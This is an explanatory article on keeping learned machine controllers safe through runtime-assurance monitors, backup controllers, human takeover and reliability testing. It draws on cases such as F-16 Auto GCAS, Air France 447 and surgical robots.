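| Switch to a backup controller | A learned flight controller banks too steeply, and a conventional autopilot levels the wings | The backup relies on the same faulty sensor |
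| Complete an emergency manoeuvre | A fighter pilot has lost consciousness in a dive, and software pulls the aircraft up | The aircraft is refuelling in flight, and a sudden climb could hit the tanker |

Every fallback a machine tries uses up time, so starting with the mildest can leave too little time for the others. Suppose a lifting robot's shoulder motor will overheat in 20 seconds, and lowering the person onto the bed takes 12. The robot can call a carer and hold still for at most eight seconds. After that it has to start lowering the person, even if the carer is already on the way. A drone that loses its radio link faces a similar limit on how long it can hover.

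### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance builds such a deadline into the control system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common version with four parts:

1. The primary controller proposes the next command. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers don't need to have verified it.
2. The backup controller continuously calculates a command that would keep the machine safe, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
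3. The monitor checks whether the machine is about to cross a safety boundary.
4. The switch passes on the primary controller's command unless the monitor detects a problem, in which case it passes on the backup's.

Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor, the backup and the switch, which may be far simpler than the neural network. They can also retrain the network without verifying those parts again. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024) describe this design as an emerging way to use machine learning in safety-critical systems.

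The primary controller still has to be good. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in it. A backup that levels the wings whenever a learned policy mishandles an approach will keep the aeroplane in the air, but the aeroplane needs the primary controller to land.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the original policy. If it switches back as soon as the machine is within its limits, that policy may push the machine out again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which wears out motors and jolts passengers. Many designs therefore keep the backup controller running until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a person having checked the fault.

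### Why the switch has to come early

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A monitor that switches to the backup only after a limit is broken therefore acts too late. It has to switch while the backup can still keep the machine safe. For a car, as for a drone approaching a cable, the latest safe moment depends on the stopping distance. If the brakes act instantly and slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop within two feet only from about 7 miles per hour or less.

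Real machines also take time to react. Suppose a surgical instrument is moving towards an artery at 50 mm a second, and its motors respond 0.3 seconds after the camera captures an image. The instrument travels 15 mm in that time. If the monitor switched to braking only when the image showed the instrument 15 mm from the artery, the instrument would reach the artery just as the motors began to brake, so the protected margin must be larger than 15 mm.

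| What uses up the margin | Distance |
|---|---|
| Delay of 0.3 seconds | 15 mm |
| Braking at 500 mm per second squared | 2.5 mm |
| Error in the measured position | 2 mm |
| Movement of the artery towards the instrument | 3 mm |
| Total | 22.5 mm |

A surgeon may need to work 10 mm from an artery, which is too close for this robot at full speed. The robot would have to slow to about 16 mm a second, or its engineers would have to cut the delay to 0.05 seconds.

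For complicated machines, no short formula gives the boundary of the safe region. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, or the machine can simulate its backup manoeuvre from its current position many times a second and switch to that manoeuvre when the simulation comes too close to a limit. The simulation has to end in a condition the machine can maintain, such as a drone hovering or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. Simulating as the machine moves handles changing surroundings better, but the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes.

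### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. The human pilot is the primary controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

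The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began, and compares it with a stored map of ground heights plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffer, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A fighter needs only this one manoeuvre because it climbs well. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that slower aircraft may not be able to climb over a ridge but can often turn away from it, so they need at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

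The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that their trust depended mainly on how well the system avoided false alarms.

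To find out how late the system should act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from these flights that pilots would not object to a recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Earlier systems had used height above the ground instead of time. Time works better because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. At 400 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up needs roughly 320 metres of height, and another 1.5 seconds of diving before it adds about 220. The system can therefore start the recovery at about 540 metres without annoying the pilot. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, the equivalent height is only about 30 metres. A fixed height of 540 metres would make low-level flying impossible, and a fixed height of 30 metres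 would be too low to prevent a crash from the steep dive.

Acting this late leaves little room for an error in the map or the aircraft's position. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed. MCAS on the 737 MAX had no comparable protection against its faulty angle sensor. Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to starting a recovery. The test pilots liked the arrows, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

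Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither total is dated, so the current figures may be higher. The count also depends on what qualifies as a save. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on F-22 fighters. The Air Force's safety centre counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin's developers considered only one a definite save, presumably because the other pilots might have recovered on their own.

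The designers aimed to prevent 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. The number of saves doesn't show whether they succeeded, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. But the 2016 recording is hard to dismiss, and other operators find the evidence convincing. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps plan to fit the technology to their F/A-18s and admit it could have prevented several fatal crashes.

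### Safety limits on the X-62A

Auto GCAS takes over completely, but a safety filter can also take over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. The filter combines two commands:

actual command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup's command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The weight w is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can still keep it safe.

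Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The filter passed all 14 tests. In one test, the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit, and the measured force briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response lagged slightly behind the command. This was harmless because the aircraft and pilot can withstand well over 4 g. A filter that protects a real structural limit would have to set its own limit lower.

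Learned controllers also flew the X-62A in 2023, when DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used them in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a neural-network controller with a related filter in a simulation based on X-62A flight data. After tuning, the filter kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

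The 2024 flights tested the filter against a pilot trying to break the limits. That is a demanding substitute for a neural network, but it doesn't show the filter correcting one in the air. In theory, it doesn't matter whether a pilot or a network proposes the command, as long as the filter's model of the aircraft is accurate. But that model ignores wind, and a network might also issue abrupt commands that no pilot would. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes sensible precautions for flying a neural network behind another aircraft. Some tests would challenge the filter with a scripted controller instead of the network, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over throughout.

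### Robots that ask for help

A backup controller can prevent a dangerous movement, but it can't resolve an ambiguous instruction, such as "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets a robot ask for help when several actions remain plausible.

1. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a score, for example 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal one and 0.10 for doing nothing.
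2. Engineers have already used conformal prediction on past requests to set a cut-off, so that the right action scores above it in, say, 90% of requests.
3. If only one action is above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several are, it asks.

With a cut-off of 0.2, both bowls remain as options, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.90, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

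A robot's success rate means little unless you also know how often it asks, because a robot that always asks will almost always do the right thing. For example, a robot might get 80 of 100 requests right without asking. If asking a question on 30 of those requests prevents 16 of the 20 mistakes, it will get 96 right and ask about two questions for each mistake avoided. That is reasonable when the robot is handling medicines, but probably too many questions when it is choosing a mug.

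As with failure detectors, the 90% may not hold in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new kitchen. Asking also can't help if the right action isn't on the list. And the robot has to ask while waiting is still safe. For example, a lifting robot should ask whether the wheelchair's brakes are on before it picks the person up.

### Predicting which recovery will work

When nobody is available to answer, a robot can try to predict which fallback will work best. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability to existing vision-language-action models without retraining them. At each decision, the robot considers continuing as planned, moving its camera for a better view, or planning a new grasp. A world model forecasts the result of each option at the same future moment, and the robot chooses the one predicted to make the most progress. This method doesn't need a separate failure detector.

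The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks. In some runs they moved the object by 4 cm partway through, and in others they blocked the camera's view of it. Each figure below is the success rate over 30 runs.

| Strategy | No disturbance | Object moved | View blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Move the camera on a fixed schedule | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
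| Grasp again on a fixed schedule | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Choice made after trying every option | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

ForkCast raised success under the two disturbances from 13.3% to 30.0%. The better of the fixed strategies reached 21.7%, only five fewer successes than ForkCast in 60 runs, so the difference could be chance. ForkCast also improved success in all four settings on a real robot, with 30 trials per method in each.

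An unsuitable recovery action can be worse than none. Moving the camera when nothing was wrong cut success from 53.3% to 36.7%. ForkCast avoided most such mistakes, and its results were close to those of a robot that could try every option before choosing. Better forecasts would therefore have improved results little in these tests. Most disturbed runs still failed, probably because none of the three options was good enough.

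The method is also a poor fit for situations where the robot can't wait. The calculation takes 1.4 seconds, and before each decision the robot has to move its camera to compare views. For one of these views, the real robot has to raise its camera and both arms by 10 cm, which takes about five seconds. If a surgical robot did that while gripping tissue, it would tear the tissue. ForkCast scores movements on progress towards the goal, not on harm, so a movement that passes close to someone's face can get the highest score.

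### Does a trusted backup always exist?

Auto GCAS's task is unusually easy in one respect, because the ground doesn't move, engineers have a map of it, and they know precisely how a fighter responds to a pull-up. A robot holding a bleeding vessel or a half-lifted person has no such map, because tissue stretches and people may twist or panic. Critics can reasonably argue that a backup for these situations would need to recognise tissue or predict a person's movements, and would therefore be as hard to verify as the policy it replaces.

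One answer is to change the task so that every stage has a simple backup. A care home could use a sling hoist that locks mechanically if the power fails, and keep the bed under the person until the sling has taken their full weight. A surgeon could clip a vessel before the robot cuts it, so that letting go would not cause bleeding. This is the most convincing answer for lifting, although it gives up some of the flexibility that makes a humanoid attractive. It is less useful in surgery, where the robot may have to control a vessel before anyone can clip it.

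Engineers can also check the backup while the machine is running instead of verifying it in advance, as *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes. Before each step, the machine checks whether the backup would have a safe plan from the state that step leads to. If not, the machine carries out the last plan that passed the check. Even a neural network could then serve as the backup. But the check depends on accurately predicting what the plan will do, and a plan that was safe a second ago may be dangerous after the patient coughs. The method is therefore more promising for a robot that can measure a person's weight and posture than for one that has to predict how scarred tissue will tear.

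A more modest option is to guarantee only part of what matters. Engineers can verify limits on force, speed or sideways drift without understanding the anatomy, as with the 5 mm abort limit in the rabbit operations. Such a limit protects the abdominal wall, but a robot can stay within it and still cut the bile duct. An abort also requires a backup. In the rabbit operation where a monitor stopped the robot, the surgeon finished by hand. For soft tissue, the trusted backup is still usually a surgeon, who has to be able to take over before the patient is harmed.

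## Can a person take back control in time?

When the robot's own monitor stopped one of the rabbit operations, a surgeon standing beside it finished by hand. Most embodied AI systems in medicine and aviation rely on a similar handover, in which a person takes control when the machine can't continue. The person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, and bring the situation back to a stable state. The handover succeeds only if:

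time to notice + understand + decide + act + stabilise < time until harm

The time until harm and the time needed to take back control are both counted from the start of the fault, so a late alarm leaves the person less time to act. If a fault will injure a patient in ten seconds and the failure detector needs three seconds to raise an alarm, the surgeon has seven seconds to prevent the injury.

### A handover 30 seconds before landing

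Driving simulators provide some of the best measurements of these times. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, but the slowest took 25.7 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

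Suppose a camera-based landing system loses sight of the runway 30 seconds before touchdown, and the pilot needs as long as these drivers did.

| Stage of the handover | Time since the system gave up | Time left before touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attentive person takes the controls | 4.6 s | 25 s |
| Typical person who was reading takes the controls | 6.1 s | 24 s |
| Slowest person takes the controls | 25.7 s | 4 s |
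| Control is steady again | 35–40 s | None |

This design would pass a test that measured only when the pilot took the controls, even though the pilot would still be overcorrecting at touchdown. Pilots train far more than drivers, so their real times may be shorter. They can also climb away instead of landing, which requires less precision and gives them several more minutes. A surgeon whose robot has just nicked an artery has no equivalent way to gain time.

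### Why automation makes takeovers harder

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge drew on industrial plants and cockpits to argue that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator who only watches an automated system gets little practice at controlling it. A skilled operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge warned that a skilled operator who has only watched for a long time may become a novice again. Knowledge that people rarely use is also harder to recall. But takeovers happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

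An operator who has to take over within seconds also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process and has no time to build one. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

People also can't watch reliably for rare faults. According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something that hardly changes. An alarm can monitor for faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A person whose insulin pump has always calculated every dose similarly lacks practice when the pump leaves automatic mode.

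Later evidence supports much, but not all, of Bainbridge's argument. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge was therefore more right about thinking skills than about manual skills, at least for pilots who had learned to fly manually before they relied on automation. She had worried that later generations would never acquire those skills.

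### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The 2012 final report from BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, gives these times:

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
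|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again, but the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
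| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends; everyone on board dies in the crash |

The co-pilots noticed the disconnection at once, and one of them acted within seconds, before either understood what had happened. They recognised that the speed readings had failed, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which relies on setting suitable pitch and thrust. After 44 seconds they had nearly stabilised the aircraft, with the wings under control and the nose lowered to about 6 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded, and the pilot pulled back again.

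The crew had about 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous. Recovery was still possible for a short time after that, but the BEA concluded that by about two minutes in, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have managed it.

The cockpit displays made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message showed this. The pilots saw a series of messages about the consequences, including one about maximum speed that may have made them fear flying too fast. A separate alert tone also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds.

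The stall warning also had a flaw. The software rejected the angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again.

### Situation awareness and misplaced trust

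According to Flight Safety Foundation, BEA director Jean-Paul Troadec said the Air France accident resulted above all from the crew losing situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The pilots had part of it, since they knew the speeds were wrong, but they never recognised the stall.

People lose situation awareness partly because they trust a machine that has worked well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. The volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. Consistent performance had apparently led busy people to stop checking. This is a problem for any robot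 that a nurse is supposed to supervise while doing other work.

People can also trust a machine too little. The BEA examined 17 similar incidents in which crews had lost their speed readings, and many crews thought the stall warning did not fit what was happening. Turbulence in cruise can briefly trigger this warning when there is little danger, and these false alarms had probably made crews less likely to believe a real one.

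A learned controller could make failures even harder to understand. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that pilots will not be able to follow such a system's calculations, however much theoretical training they receive, unless the system also provides explanations. But a useful explanation may be very short. A message that the speed readings disagreed, with the name of the procedure, would have given the Air France crew much of the information they lacked, without any account of the autopilot's calculations.

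### Training for a surprise

Both Air France co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier. That exercise took place at low altitude and produced none of the messages they saw over the Atlantic. BEA also notes that pilots in training more or less know which failures to expect.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots abnormal events in a simulator, sometimes in the form familiar from training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded correctly and with little variation to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and varied much more. A hospital that rehearses a robot failure at an announced time will probably overestimate how well its staff would cope with a real one.

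### A pilot alone, with a colleague asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, examined whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. In an emergency, the sleeping pilot has to wake up, return to the controls and understand a situation that developed while they slept. People are often confused and slow just after waking. Rutten and colleagues found that this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes.

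Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe the first of the project's two simulator experiments in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*. Five crews arrived at three in the morning and later flew an A320 simulator. In three crews, the flying pilot had to wake the other pilot after 67 minutes because their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews had the same emergency 40 minutes after a full rest period. Nobody had warned the crews that the rest might be cut short.

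The two groups completed the actions for the engine fire equally fast. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague did everything alone and reported more effort. With three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. It also measured speed on a practised checklist, and sleep inertia may harm judgement more than that speed.

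The second experiment tested judgement more closely, but its resting pilots did not sleep. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews fly an A350 simulator while one pilot waited in a briefing room or coffee bar. When called for help, that pilot returned within about two minutes but was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. Five of the nine returning pilots did not fully follow this rule when a passenger fell ill, and six of nine did not when two hydraulic systems failed.

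A safety plan can't depend on a recovery period that most people cut short, even in a simulator. Their impatience is understandable, and some pilots said that adrenaline would wake them sooner. The lone pilots did need help. During the hydraulic failures, three of the nine rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 on a ten-point scale. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this triggered another alert.

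The other danger is that the lone pilot becomes ill. In a simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect incapacitation. They found no sensor system that could match a second pilot, who can see sweating or odd inputs and ask a question. Cabin crew could check regularly, but they might arrive too late. Even a healthy pilot could need the toilet while the second pilot was still groggy from sleep.

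The project concluded that equivalent safety can't currently be demonstrated. This does not prove that flying with one pilot in cruise would be less safe, particularly since manufacturers did not share details of all their planned systems. EASA says that new cockpit technology and more research are needed before it can explore whether such flights are feasible. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) argues that although pilots already sleep in turns on long-haul flights, those flights carry extra pilots, so their records can't predict how boredom or sleep inertia would affect a crew of two.

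### When a surgeon takes over

Surgeons usually watch the robot throughout and can take control without leaving the room, but they may have very little time to do so. An instrument 10 mm from an artery and moving toward it at 5 mm a second will reach it in two seconds. Merat's drivers took longer to regain steady control than the learned policy in the rabbit experiment took to finish an entire operation. A surgeon who needed as long as those drivers would not have steady control until after such an operation had ended.

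Surgical experiments offer better evidence on planned sharing of control than on emergency takeovers. Saeidi and colleagues (2018) used the STAR robot to cut patterns in pig fat while blood partly hid the line. Their software divided control between robot and operator according to how accurate each was likely to be at each point. Compared with fully manual control, sharing improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's working time to 44%. The operator took part whenever the robot was weak, so the experiment did not test whether someone watching passively could take over after a sudden failure.

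Asking the surgeon to approve a step before it begins, as in the artificial-kidney and rabbit experiments, keeps the surgeon involved without requiring a rushed reaction. Approval in advance doesn't help if the patient moves or a vessel tears halfway through a cut.

### Which remedies work?

**Keeping the machine in partial control** is one of the most promising remedies because it lets the person think without also having to steer. In the A350 experiment, the autopilot kept working after both hydraulic failures. Several pilots said the same situation would have been much harder in a less automated aircraft, and Rutten and colleagues treat a working autopilot as a requirement for flying alone. This remedy doesn't help if the failure disables the automation itself, as the loss of airspeed readings did on Air France 447.

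Early warnings give people more time. In the medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. A graded warning could start with a quiet notice that a robot is near its limits and become urgent only if the risk rises. However, early warnings produce more false alarms. Pilots told researchers they would hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, for something that might prove minor. They wanted clear criteria so that they wouldn't have to make the decision themselves.

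Bainbridge adds that automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. A robot that pushes harder and harder to keep its path straight should therefore report the rising force, even while the path looks normal.

**Regular practice** works best when it includes surprises. In a study by Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who trained with varied, unpredictable simulator exercises did better in a later surprise test than pilots who trained with predictable ones. After the Air France 447 crash, BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Surgeons could take manual control during easy parts of an operation, but practising an emergency on a patient would be unethical, so they need simulators for that.

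**Checking that the person is ready** is sensible but hard. A camera can detect closed eyes more easily than confusion. EASA's guidance for short cockpit naps relies on time instead, with up to 45 minutes of rest followed by 20 minutes of recovery. A fixed wait is easy to enforce on a quiet flight, but the A350 crews showed how quickly people abandon it in an emergency. If there is time, it might be better to have the person state the problem and the next step before handing over control.

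**Showing the machine's uncertainty** has mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Instructors who saw continuously updated confidence in the diagnosis had fewer stalls than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. They were also more likely to try a different response when their first one did not work.

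But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people a model's confidence did not improve their final decisions when they used the model to predict strangers' incomes. People relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should. But they had little knowledge that the model lacked, so they could rarely do better when its confidence was low. A surgeon may have information about the patient that the robot lacks, which is a reason to expect showing confidence to help more in surgery. The displayed risk must also be accurate, and the catheter robot's was not in its physical tests.

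### Rescues that leave no accident report

Accident reports make people look worse than they are, because a pilot who fixes a problem rarely appears in one. To correct for this, Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) used an estimate that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights. Of roughly 244 million flights in ten years, that is almost 49 million, compared with about 310 accidents that involved human error. By this count, pilots succeeded about 157,000 times for each such accident.

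The number exaggerates how often pilots prevent disasters, since most malfunctions would not have caused a crash. A fairer count would include only flights that would have ended badly without a pilot, but nobody has a reliable figure for those. Still, BEA's 17 incidents support the basic point that pilots do prevent disasters. Those crews lost their speed readings in conditions like those of Air France 447, often misjudged the stall warning and rarely used the correct procedure, yet they kept their planes flying. In one incident both pilots pulled the nose up at first, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

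There is also good evidence that a human fallback can make some tasks more dangerous. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds of the Air France emergency without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. Software that only levelled the wings might therefore have avoided the climb that led to the stall. Automatic ground-collision avoidance takes control from pilots because an unconscious or distracted person can't respond in time. Bainbridge had already concluded that when a failure must be handled within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that a system should not be built if no such response is possible and failure would be unacceptable.

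Medical data are harder to interpret. Most episodes of severe low blood sugar in one insulin dataset appeared to follow doses given by hand, and the excessive drift in the rabbit operations occurred under human control. But people and software control these machines in different situations, with people taking over at meals, for example, or to position the instruments. The data therefore show that manual control can cause harm, but not that the software would have done better at the same moments.

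The case for a human fallback is strongest when the problem is unusual and the person has several minutes to think. Even then, a second person can help. In the A350 experiment, a pilot working alone while dealing with the sick passenger chose to divert to an airport that was closed. He discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the returning captain.

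## How much testing would show that such a system is safe enough?

Because people can't always take over in time, a hospital or airline needs to know how often a machine will fail before relying on it. The most direct way to find out is to run the machine many times and count the failures. But good machines rarely fail, and a long series of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a run of successes can show

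If a machine fails on a share p of its runs, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A machine with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For large n, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

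| Test without a failure | Runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit operations that the learned policy controlled | 3 | 63% |
| Gallbladders clipped and cut by SRT-H | 8 | 31% |
| Airbus landings by camera, if all were perfect | 30 | 9.5% |
| A larger trial | 300 | 1% |
| A very large trial | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer could make the gallbladder result look better by counting tasks instead of operations. The robot in *SRT-H* completed 17 tasks on each organ, or 136 in total, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 2.2% per task. But a robot that failed 2.2% of its tasks would still fail in 31% of 17-task operations, so counting tasks does not make the patient any safer.

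It is much easier to show that a machine is unreliable than to show that it is safe enough. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, published research typically reports that general-purpose robot models succeed 80% to 90% of the time in controlled benchmarks. A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs. Testing becomes impractical only for machines that fail rarely enough to be worth approving.

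### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers usually translate this into less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this requirement is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

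Showing that such a system is safe enough by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Boeing 737s flew some 240 million hours in 17 years, so at that pace they would take more than 200 years to fly three billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated a stricter case, with one failure per billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected time to the first failure was 114 years.

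Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing, but not by nearly enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. The observer could expect a million failure-free hours only if they had believed something close to that before the test.

Such belief could come from a developer's record. If a company's methods have produced ten safe systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be safe. That is encouraging, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance that it will be unsafe is far higher than one in a billion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a more cautious way to combine earlier evidence with road tests of self-driving cars, which could make testing feasible if confidence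 is already fairly high. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the most extreme requirements would still need very strong beliefs before testing.

### When the runs are too similar

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and represent real use. If a robot turns patients 300 times without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. But if the team tested it on the same ten people 30 times each, and its success depends mainly on body shape, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the bound is about 26%.

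One run can also affect the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes simulated factory tasks in which each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. Treating the jobs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

*SurgVIL* (2026) gives an example of unrepresentative tests. A learned policy for a needle task succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a suture pad, enough to support a claim that it succeeds more than 60% of the time on the pad. On pig tissue, it succeeded once in 20 attempts. Another version succeeded 19 times on the pad but never on pig tissue.

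### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without hurting anyone, and testers can focus those trials on conditions likely to cause failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes software that searches for disturbances that make a robot fail, or for the most likely of these. This is a good way to find faults for engineers to fix, but it does not show how often the robot will fail in service.

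Importance sampling can answer that question. Testers deliberately include too many dangerous cases, then give each run a weight:

weight = share of such cases in service ÷ share in the test

Suppose a patient's arm is trapped under the body in one turn in 1,000. Testers simulate 1,000 turns and include a trapped arm in 500 of them.

| Simulated turns | Share in service | Share in the test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
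|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm trapped | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 of 500 | 0.2 |
| Arm free | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or one in 5,000. In 1,000 ordinary turns, the testers would have had an 82% chance of seeing no failure.

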